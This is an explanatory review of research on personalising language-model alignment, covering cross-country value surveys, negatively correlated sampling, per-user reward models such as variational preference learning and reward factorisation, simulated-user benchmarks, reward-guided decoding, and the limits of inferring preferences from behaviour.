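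The survey covered 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or productivity tips, and chose among four answers to each. For prompts on the two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values, two answers leaned in opposite directions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. A choice scored 0 for traditional or survival values, 0.5 for balanced, and 1 for secular-rational or self-expression values, and a person's score on each dimension was the average. Scores varied widely within each country but differed little between countries.

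The team then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned. In English, every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and the models' scores matched only 41% of the human scores. The lean was milder in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

To get the 41%, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model reached on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This compares leanings and doesn't measure how many people disliked the models' answers. The default answer was popular. Americans chose it 61% of the time, and even in India, where it did worst, people chose it 35% of the time, against 25% by chance. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their main analysis because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other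 answers, which gave that side two options out of four. When these choices are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, though many still lean towards survival values, and the spread between traditional and secular remains even.

Leaving out the default choices also makes each person's score less reliable. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, but an average American has only five or six non-default choices among them, or roughly three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would score something other than "balanced" over three prompts 74% of the time. Some of the variety among people is therefore due to chance, and the published scores are not enough to determine how much. The uniformity of the models is a more reliable finding, since each model answered every prompt 20 times.

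### Why training cannot recover what the answers leave out

Developers usually obtain candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers included none with traditional or survival values. The averages they give separately are slightly worse than that range for traditional values, which appeared in only 15% of sets, while survival values appeared in 30%. More randomness did not reliably help, because different words can express the same outlook.

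Suppose a user's reward for an answer is r(y) = θ·v(y) + s(y), where v(y) is how traditional the answer is, θ is how much this user likes that, and s(y) covers everything else. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards:

r(a) − r(b) = θ·(v(a) − v(b)) + s(a) − s(b)

If both answers are equally secular, v(a) − v(b) is zero and θ has no effect on the choice. A devout user and an atheist with otherwise identical tastes would then make the same choices, however many such comparisons they were given. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a grieving user might want an answer that affirms her faith, but if all four answers are secular, she can only pick the one she minds least.

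Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with one instruction, which told a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

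To test whether this helps training, the team took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then chose the answer closest to a target value, and the team trained models on those choices. For DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, the table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model's answer was closer to the target value than the original model's. A score of 50 means training brought no overall improvement.

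| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Traditional | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Self-expression | 68 | 63 | 96 |
| Survival | 51 | 62 | 81 |

Across four methods, two model sizes and four values, negatively correlated answers from one model did better than answers from 21 models in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was the smaller model with survival values, when Zhang and colleagues put ten examples in its prompt instead of training it. They summarise the gains from fine-tuning as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, which somewhat overstates the results for secular-rational values, which ranged from 55% to 70%.

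This is good evidence that the choice of candidates limits what training can learn, but much weaker evidence about learning one person's values. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who cared about a single value and judged over 5,000 prompts, which no real user will do. Zhang and colleagues deliberately had GPT-4o grade the results too, to test whether training could pick up its preference at all, but this means no human confirmed the improvement. They also acknowledge that they tested only these two dimensions and that their positive result is weaker than their negative one.

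Varied candidate answers may harm training on pooled preferences, because the results depend on which answers annotators compare. But that problem comes from averaging over people who disagree, so it should largely go away if developers fit each person's choices separately.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 identified annotators in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinions, and they explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. All of them needed some English, even those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, so the dataset leaves out people who speak no English.

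### Separating disagreement from noise

Two people who choose differently may have different tastes, but one of them may also have been careless or had no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticizes research on disagreement for concentrating on how to combine preferences and paying less attention to whether annotators hold the preferences their choices seem to express. The paper says they often do, but that this varies by task and by person, and that the field lacks tools for finding out when.

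Asking people the same thing twice would help. Suppose person u picks answer a over answer b with probability p_u, independently each time. Then

(chance that one person chooses the same way twice) − (chance that two people choose the same way) = 2 · Var(p_u)

The variance of p_u is zero if everyone has the same leaning, and grows as people's leanings differ more. This is why repeated judgments from the same person can distinguish a divided population from a uniform one with the same overall win rates.

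Researchers rarely ask people to judge the same pair of answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", not far from the 50% expected by chance.

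A person who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time would make the same choice on 68% of repeats, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If that describes these participants, and ignoring ties, even a perfect model of their tastes could predict at most about 80% of their choices. The 80% is only a rough estimate, because with 75 repeats, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 57% to 79% for the self-agreement rate.

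InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, more often than participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves when they repeated a judgment. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the groups judged different material. Each participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, so the study can't show how often different people agree on the same pair. Community Alignment's shared prompts can provide that measure. Until someone collects both repeat judgments and judgments from different people on the same answers, it will remain unknown how much disagreement reflects lasting personal differences. The repeat judgments do suggest that a slight preference recorded once is poor evidence about a person.

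### Do 21 categories cover most preferences?

Learning an individual's preferences would be much easier if people differed in only a few ways. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) claim that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals.

They started with Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations in which people chose between two models' answers, and kept 18,319 choices. For each choice, GPT-4o was given both answers and the one the person preferred, and listed possible reasons for the preference. This produced 4,469 different labels, such as "conciseness". GPT-4o grouped the labels into 230 categories, and the team kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the choices. Those 21 categories contain over 89% of the 4,469 labels.

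So the 89% is a share of the labels that a language model came up with, not of the variation between people. Calculating the latter would require comparing one person's choices with another's, which the method never does. The most common categories were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). Nearly everyone wants an accurate answer, so accuracy can explain many choices without explaining any difference between two users. Thoroughness and conciseness are more likely to reveal such differences because they conflict, but the analysis doesn't show whether different people wanted them or the same people wanted them on different occasions.

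Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain choices from the dataset by ticking reasons on a list. They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. This agreement makes GPT-4o's reasons plausible, but the raters, like GPT-4o, were guessing why strangers had made those choices.

The categories may still be useful, since a system could describe each user by 21 weights instead of starting from nothing. But PRISM's median participant supplies fewer than 21 comparisons. The weights also change with the subject. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humour mattered in conversations about the arts but hardly at all in those about computing.

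### Simulated users

Testing a personalised system requires the user's opinion of its new answers. A stored dataset contains opinions only of old answers, and asking the same people again after every change to a method is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use simulated users, which can judge any answer at any time.

For a benchmark of this kind, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight good answers to each, all from strong models of the time. They then took ten publicly available reward models and defined each simulated user i by a set of weights:

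R_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_b^i · RM_b(x, y)

Here RM_b(x, y) is the score that reward model b gives to answer y, and the weights are positive and add up to one. The team drew the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. A very small α puts nearly all the weight on one reward model, while a large α makes all users alike. The main experiments used α = 0.05, which gives each user an effective number of about 1.4 reward models (one divided by the expected sum of squared weights), so most users closely match one of the ten.

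The 1,000 simulated users often disagreed, and the most popular answer won a majority of them on only about half the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead gave a reward model written descriptions of 1,000 people and had it choose on their behalf, one answer won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts. But the variety among the simulated users may not resemble the variety among people. The ten reward models used to simulate them learned from pooled judgements, so differences between the models may come from their training data and design as much as from anything personal. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, whereas the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed or dropped about a third of their preferences within three days.

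Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated population's answers with real answers to American opinion polls. The population scored 0.839 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, which is higher than any language model scored in an earlier study. The score compares populations rather than individuals, so if 70% of Americans and 70% of simulated users pick the same option, the match on that question is perfect even if no simulated user has the combination of views that any American holds. Zollo and colleagues offer the simulated users as a difficult practice environment and don't claim that they closely imitate people. This use is reasonable because a method that can't learn a fixed, noiseless preference is unlikely to do better with a real one.

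Other studies give a language model information about the user and have it act as the judge. Their results appear to conflict. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read a user's profile and picked the more personalised and useful of two answers, for 419 pairs. A language model given the same task agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the users themselves chose, a language model with access to their stored memories correctly predicted 59.6% of choices, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored about the same.

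The most likely explanation is that the students and the model were both outsiders working from the same description. Their agreement shows that they interpreted the profile similarly, but the person it describes never gave an opinion. The second study tested the judges only on pairs where the user had a clear preference, so noise in the users' choices can't explain all of the shortfall. On the same pairs, a small model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%.

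The automatic judges were also biased towards answers that drew on the user's stored memories, choosing them substantially more often than the users did. Tuning an assistant to score well with such a judge would probably make it bring up personal details more than its users like, and the benchmark would record this as an improvement.

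## Learning a reward function for each user

The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which is far too few to train a reward model for that person alone. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a separate reward model for each of five real annotators who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. With 1,000 comparisons from each annotator, the separate models correctly predicted 56% of choices, while one model trained on everyone's comparisons predicted 59%. With 35,000 from each, the separate models reached 62% and the pooled model 64%.

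A separate reward model for each user does badly because it has to learn everything about good answers from one person's few choices, including that answers should be accurate and on topic. Most of this is the same for everyone, so researchers try to learn the common part from many users and use each person's choices only to learn how that person differs. This can work only if the same kinds of differences recur across users.

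### Encoding a user's choices as a vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarise a user's choices in a short list of numbers, the vector z. Suppose a user has picked the shorter answer about the wine stain and the shorter answers to two other prompts. The method works as follows:

1. A language model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers that represents its content.
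2. A smaller network, the encoder, takes the chosen and rejected answers from all three comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z. The distribution has a mean and a variance for each coordinate, so it can be wide when the choices reveal little.
3. The system draws a z from this distribution and joins it to the numbers for a new answer. Another network turns the result into a score, r(x, y, z).
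4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns differences between scores into predicted choices, as in ordinary training.

Nobody decides in advance what the coordinates of z mean. Training adjusts the networks together to maximise

E[log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z))] − β · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the model predicts the user's choices well. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p is a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. The penalty grows as q moves further from p, so z should carry information about the user only when that information improves the predictions. The model needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder can produce a z from a handful of choices, which Poddar and colleagues compare to a survey of two to eight questions.

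The researchers tested variational preference learning on artificial users built from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The researchers removed comparisons on which the two types agreed, which left little for a pooled model, trained on everyone's choices together, to learn. With Llama-2-7B, the pooled reward model predicted 47% of choices correctly and variational preference learning predicted 76%. With four types of user and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 53% and 61%. These results show that a few choices can be enough to identify which of a few known types a user belongs to. Learning a taste that no earlier user had would be much harder.

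The learned rewards also varied greatly in scale from one z to another, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This is a Borda count for one person, and because it doesn't average over people who disagree, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the raw rewards.

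### Why the model can stop using z

The scoring network can predict many choices from the prompt and answer alone, without z. If z is noisy early in training, the network may learn to ignore it. Encoding information about the user then doesn't improve the predictions, and the encoder can avoid the KL penalty by producing the same distribution for everyone. This is called posterior collapse, and it turns the personalised model back into a pooled one.

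Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that in variational preference learning with four types of user, the encoder's output didn't vary between users at any setting they tried. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the method correctly predicted 57.1% of choices, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary pooled model.

Their remedy begins with an imaginary opposite of each user. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison and run the result through the encoder. In a run where z was working, the mean for the opposite user had roughly the same size as the original and the opposite sign, while the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, swapping the answers changed nothing. Swap-guided preference learning therefore adds a penalty:

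½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the mean, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η is a weight. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the penalty is zero when the means are opposed and the log-variances agree. Kim and Kim also let the distribution of z take more complicated shapes than a bell curve, and give z more influence on the score when it carries a clear signal.

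With four types of user, accuracy rose to 62.2%, and training took less than 1% longer. The penalty alone can't guarantee this improvement, because the imaginary opposite of a sensible user also prefers inaccurate answers. An encoder could satisfy the penalty by giving all real users the same z, meaning "likes good answers", and all their opposites the reverse. The encoder's output did vary between real users, which is important evidence that the full method works.

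The results with two types are less encouraging. At the setting Kim and Kim used for their main comparison, about 91% of z's coordinates varied between users under the original method, but its accuracy was 62.7%, only slightly above the pooled model's 62.6%. The swap-guided version reached 63.7%. So an encoder can produce a different z for each user without improving the predictions much. Their pooled model also did far better than the one in the original study, probably because their test included more pairs on which the types agreed. The gains in the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

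### Shared base rewards and personal weights

Another design replaces z with a set of weights. It assumes that a few base rewards, shared by everyone, are enough to describe what people like, and that users differ only in how much each one matters to them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

Each φ_k scores an answer on one quality, and w_uk is the weight that user u gives it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) uses this design, as does LoRE (2025). Developers train the base rewards φ_k and the training users' weights together, on comparisons that record who made them. For a new user, they keep the base rewards fixed and fit only the K weights. The approach is called low-rank because a table of every user's score for every answer could be rebuilt from K columns.

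Suppose there are two base rewards, one for brevity and one for explanation, and each user's weights are non-negative and add up to one. (In practice the base rewards come from training and may not correspond to qualities with names.) The short answer about the wine stain scores 2 for brevity and 0 for explanation, and the long answer scores 0 and 2. For a user with weight w on brevity, the short answer leads by

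2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2

If a new user picks the short answer in seven of ten comparisons like this one, the best fit gives that answer a lead of log(7/3), or about 0.85. The corresponding value of w is 0.71, so the weight on explanation is 0.29.

The system can now score answers to a question the user has not asked before, such as how to descale a kettle. One answer scores 1.5 for brevity and 0.5 for explanation, so it is worth 0.71 × 1.5 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 1.21 to this user. Another scores 0.5 for brevity and 2 for explanation, so it is worth 0.94. The system picks the first answer and estimates a 57% chance that the user would choose it over the second. For a user with the opposite weights, it would pick the second.

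Ten comparisons leave these weights uncertain, because a user who cared equally about both qualities could easily have made the same choices by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for recording only one best guess of each user's weights and for estimating them without using patterns shared with other users.

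The model can't fit every user. When the weights must add up to one, the largest possible lead in the wine-stain comparison is 2, which gives a probability of 88%. That is too low for someone who always picks the short answer. Allowing weights of any size would solve this. The problem is more serious when a user cares about something the base rewards don't measure. If two answers are equally brief and equally explanatory, but one is warm and the other brusque, the model predicts a 50% chance for each, whatever the weights are. More choices from this user wouldn't help, and they might make the fitted weights misleading. If warm answers also tend to be longer, a user who picks them for their warmth will look like someone who dislikes brevity.

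### When the training users are varied enough

Developers can add a base reward for warmth only if the training data reveal one. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies how users must differ for the shared structure to be learnable, assuming that rewards have the form w_u · φ(x, y).

If every training user puts equal weight on brevity and explanation, their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores. A model that rated an answer one point too high on brevity and one point too low on explanation would predict the same choices as an accurate model. If half the users instead gave brevity a weight of 0.8 and explanation 0.2, and the other half did the reverse, the same error would change the first group's predicted reward by +0.6 and the second's by −0.6, so their choices would reveal it.

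In general, let g be the error in the base scores. The average of (w_u · g)² over users measures how much the error changes their rewards. It is zero in the first population and 0.36 in the second. Kang requires this average to stay above zero for errors that would make the system recommend a worse answer, even when the estimated weights are almost exactly right, but not for errors that never change anyone's best answer.

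Kang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning at the fastest rate. When it holds, the total reward that users lose through wrong recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. The system can fit all the data so far and favour the answers it scores highest, without experimenting deliberately. When the condition fails, the losses of any learner in a broad class keep growing, though ever more slowly. With a fixed dataset, the condition means that halving the permitted loss requires a constant number of extra comparisons, whereas a slower rate would require doubling the total number.

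The theorem also assumes that the reward for every user's best answer is higher than the reward for their second-best by some minimum amount. A model that estimates existing users' rewards almost correctly will therefore also identify their best answers, so it is hard to see how a finite group of users could fail the condition as Kang defines it.

Kang counts losses only among the users who supply the data. In the population with equal weights, confusing brevity with explanation harms nobody, because everyone cares only about the sum of the two, but it would harm a new user who wanted only brevity. Serving new users well therefore takes more variety among the users who supply the data than the theorem requires.

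### Comparing methods on the same users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three groups of users: the five annotators who judged Reddit summaries, eight reward models from PersonalLLM acting as users, and the six artificial users in P-SOUPS, who have deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The table shows the percentage of choices that five of the methods predicted correctly with the most training data.

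| Method | Reddit annotators | PersonalLLM users | P-SOUPS users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 64 | 74 | 49 |
| A separate model per user | 62 | 86 | 80 |
| Personalised reward model | 68 | 88 | 86 |
| Variational preference learning | 64 | 74 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation | 59 | 81 | 51 |

The personalised reward model learns a vector for each user directly and trains on two predictions, one using that vector and one using a generic user's. It was the most accurate for all three groups. But for the real annotators, it beat pooling by only four points, compared with 37 for the users built to disagree. This is at least partly because the annotators rarely disagreed. A majority vote among them matched each annotator's own choices 81–87% of the time.

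Average accuracy can hide poor results for unusual users. One of the PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, which is worse than a coin toss. A separate model reached 71%, but the personalised reward model, which had the best average accuracy, reached only 57%. Information from the other seven users seems to have pulled its predictions towards their tastes.

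Variational preference learning also scored 35% for this user. Its reported accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users. A model that had stopped using z would give this result, though Dong and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

Group preference optimisation did best for the unusual user, at 81%, but fell to 46% and 49% for two others. It trains a small network across many users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples, which makes it better suited to new users. In a separate test on PersonalLLM, it predicted 83% of a new user's choices after 30 comparisons, while a pooled model predicted 74% and a separate model trained on that user's full data predicted 85%. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the same 30 comparisons lowered its accuracy to 71%. The 83% result is the best evidence here that 30 comparisons can be enough, but the users were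 perfectly consistent and came from a small family of reward models, so a new user probably resembled someone the network had already seen.

PRISM is a harder test that uses data from real people. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on 1,232 participants, with about 22 comparisons each, and tested them on 139 others. On the full test set, a pooled reward model predicted 64.5% of choices and the best personalised method predicted 62.7%. On a separate dataset of Reddit summaries, with about 2,100 comparisons from each of ten training users and 100 from each new user, LoRE reached 82.6% and the pooled model 73.7%. The users in that dataset had simple, opposed tastes in style, which may have helped, as may the larger amount of data per user. Rezk and colleagues also report that some published code did not reproduce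 its original results, so the PRISM figures may understate what these methods can do.

### The safety cost

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce safety by up to 20%. They started from a reward model that preferred the safe answer in 92% of safety tests, trained it further on users' preferences, and tested it again. After training on P-SOUPS, separate models for each user scored 82% on average.

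But the pooled model trained on the same data fell further, to 70%, as did a model that received each user's ID in the prompt. Separate models also lost less than the pooled one on PersonalLLM, scoring 88% against 83%. On the Reddit summaries, the separate models rose slightly to 93%, while the pooled model fell to 87%. The decline therefore seems to come from further training on preference data that doesn't teach safety. Personalisation itself may not be the cause, but anyone personalising a reward model would still have to deal with the decline. These tests measured how reward models ranked existing answers, so the effect on an assistant's own answers could be larger or smaller.

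### What 76% on Personalized RewardBench measures

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which of two good answers suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society comes from a different user and has a list of about five points that the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that covered those points and another that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

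Human raters gave the chosen answers 4.8–4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's personal requirements, and the rejected answers about 1.5. They also rated the rejected answers slightly lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, at 4.3–4.7 compared with 4.9–5.0 for the chosen answers. So the two answers in each pair differ mainly in how well they suit the user.

Gemini-3-Flash had the best score, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, and scored 72.36% on arts and 75.51% on society. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the best models struggle with personalisation. But in this test the models saw only the question and the answers, not the user's history. They could do better than chance only because the points a user wanted often made the answer look better in general. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the answers.

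The result shows that a general sense of quality is enough to get about three quarters of the choices right. Adding each user's past questions to the reward model's input lowered accuracy. When the team instead trained another model to predict the user's list of points from those questions, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it. Reward models may therefore make better use of a short statement of what a user wants than of raw evidence about that user.

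Ma and colleagues also tested whether scores on their benchmark predict how well a reward model improves an assistant's answers. They had six reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, and also used each one to train a small policy. The rank correlation between benchmark score and answer quality was 0.26 for choosing answers and 0.37 for training policies. The correlations for two older benchmarks were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14, but with only six models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

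### Good rankings don't guarantee good answers

A reward model that ranks finished answers correctly still has to help the assistant write new ones. Training a separate policy for each user is expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, in which all users share one policy and the personal reward steers it during writing. At each step, the system takes the most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

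log π(v | x, text so far) + λ · r_u(x, text so far + v)

where v is a possible next token and λ sets how strongly the reward counts. This requires the reward model to score unfinished text. Most reward models learn only from complete answers, and half an answer may give little sign of whether the whole will be short, warm or correct.

To test the combined system, Rezk and colleagues measured its policy accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the formula gives the user's preferred answer the higher total. The rank correlation between ordinary ranking accuracy and policy accuracy was only 0.08–0.31 on the Reddit summaries and 0.17–0.29 on PRISM. This correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the methods identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. At 0.31, the two measures put about 66% of pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

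A method that trains a small network for each user had a ranking accuracy of 77% but a policy accuracy of only 50–55%. The policy scored 62–65% without the reward, so the reward made it less accurate at identifying what users preferred. LoRE did much better, with a ranking accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%.

Policy accuracy is still measured on answers that already exist. To test writing, Rezk and colleagues had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. They measured word overlap with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

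| Method | Ranking accuracy | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or reward | not applicable | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Examples of the user's choices in the prompt | not applicable | 48.9 |

A gap of nearly 20 points in ranking accuracy made no difference to the titles. In the last row, the system used no reward model and put eight relevant examples from the same user in the prompt. This did best with the two larger policies, but it did slightly worse than no personalisation with the smallest, which has half a billion parameters.

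One weakness of the test is that the rejected title in each comparison came from another paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model could pick the right title by matching the topic, without learning the researcher's style. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since a researcher might have been happy with many different titles, but it avoids the circularity of using a reward model to score titles it helped to write. The pooled reward model scored its own guided titles higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but their word overlap was only half a point higher.

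### Drift

Drift, a method that Minbeom Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, also steers the answer while the policy is writing, but does not need a reward model trained on complete answers. It starts from a list of named attributes, such as formality or humour. For each attribute, a small language model runs with an instruction to write in that way and again without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities shows how well a piece of text fits the attribute. Drift uses a few dozen of the user's past choices to infer how much weight each attribute should have, then adds the weighted differences to the main model's own scores:

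log π(v) + Σ_k w_uk · [log π_small(v | attribute k) − log π_small(v)]

All the probabilities also depend on the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the main model gives "Rinse" and "Because" each a 50% chance of coming next in the answer about the wine stain. An instruction to be brief triples the small model's odds of "Rinse" over "Because". If the user's weight on brevity is 0.7, Drift multiplies the main model's odds by 3^0.7, or about 2.2, which raises the chance of "Rinse" to 68%.

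Drift uses the probabilities that language models already assign to every next token, so it doesn't need a model trained on complete answers to judge partial ones. Users don't have to name the attributes they care about, because Drift infers the weights from their choices. But developers still have to write the list of attributes. If a user cares about warmth and the list omits it, Drift can't give it a weight and may attribute the user's choices to humour instead.

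## Why behaviour does not settle what a user prefers

Reward models and Drift learn from direct comparisons between answers, but most of what people type to an assistant is less direct evidence of their preferences. They ask for help with emails, recipes and code to get something done, and any sign of their tastes is incidental. Inferring a preference from such behaviour requires assumptions about how preferences lead people to act, and a longer record of the same behaviour often can't replace those assumptions.

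### Two emails about dinner

Bayes' rule describes how a piece of behaviour should change a belief about a preference:

P(preference | behaviour) ∝ P(preference) · P(behaviour | preference)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability we give the preference before seeing the behaviour. The second is the likelihood, the probability that someone with the preference would behave this way. To get the updated probability of the preference, we multiply these two terms, do the same for each rival explanation, and divide the preference's product by the total of all the products.

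Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks an assistant to polish an email accepting an invitation to a vegetarian dinner. One user in ten is vegetarian, and a vegetarian would send such an email with probability 0.60 and anyone else with probability 0.15. The email raises the probability that this user is vegetarian from 0.10 to (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15), or 0.31. A second, independent email about another vegetarian dinner raises it to 0.64.

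If only one user in fifty were vegetarian, the same two emails would raise the estimated probability that this user is vegetarian to only 0.25. The prior usually has to come from other people, such as earlier users or the population of the user's country. So even an inference about one person starts from an average, and users with rare preferences have to supply more evidence before the system can infer those preferences.

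The figure of 0.64 also assumes that the two emails are independent. If both dinners are with the same vegetarian friend, a user who accepted the first invitation will probably accept the second, whatever she likes to eat. The likelihood of the second email might then be 0.90 if she is vegetarian and 0.80 if she is not, which raises the probability that she is vegetarian only from 0.31 to 0.33. A system that treated ten emails about dinners with this friend as independent would put that probability above 99.99%.

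Even the first email may reflect the friend's preference rather than the user's. If the system were told from the start that the friend had chosen the menu, the likelihoods might be 0.60 and 0.50, and the belief would reach only 0.12. If the user was polishing the email for her father, the email would be almost no evidence about her own diet.

Researchers who build systems to infer what people want often use the same rule, in a method called Bayesian inverse planning. *AutoToM* (2025) describes it as taking a model of how beliefs and goals produce behaviour and running it backwards. For each possible combination of belief and goal, the system predicts what a person would do and compares that with what the user did. Beliefs matter because the user may have accepted the dinner thinking the restaurant also served fish.

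*MindZero* (2026) applies the method to assistants that offer help without waiting for a request. It uses all of a user's past behaviour together, which in principle allows for the repeated dinners with one friend. But exact calculation can be intractable, because there are infinitely many possible mental states and each needs its own forecast of behaviour. Practical systems therefore have to work with a limited set of explanations and can't infer any outside that set.

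### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

The result in the example depended mostly on the likelihoods of 0.60 and 0.15, which cannot be learned from the emails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem remains even with a complete record of what one identified person would do in every situation. It is therefore more serious than the problem with anonymous comparisons, which can't reveal a population's average preference.

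Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Suppose a user always orders the vegetarian dish. She might like vegetarian food and have a planner that picks what she likes, hate it and have a planner that picks what she hates, or want nothing in particular and order by routine. All three explanations predict the same orders in every restaurant. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

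Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Any such pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so a description of the behaviour is close to the minimum length. The account in which the user wants nothing and follows a routine adds almost nothing to that description. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so "hates it and picks what she hates" is about as simple as "likes it and picks what she likes". A realistic account, with the size of each of her biases, is probably longer than the routine. (They argue for this last step but don't prove it.)

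The theory that people order what they hate is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that rejecting it requires an assumption about people that observation alone can't justify. They call this a normative assumption. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake. The theorem is therefore a reason to state the assumptions and test them where possible, not to give up on inferring preferences.

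Sensible assumptions about how preferences produce choices can lead to very different conclusions. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated people who preferred short or long sentences, using language models trained only on sentences of that length. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, with each sentence weighted by its probability, both simulated people nearly always chose short sentences over long ones. Even the one who preferred long sentences chose the short one 97% of the time, because any particular long sentence has a very low probability. Under a rule that corrected for length, that figure fell to 5%, while the one who preferred short sentences still chose them almost every time.

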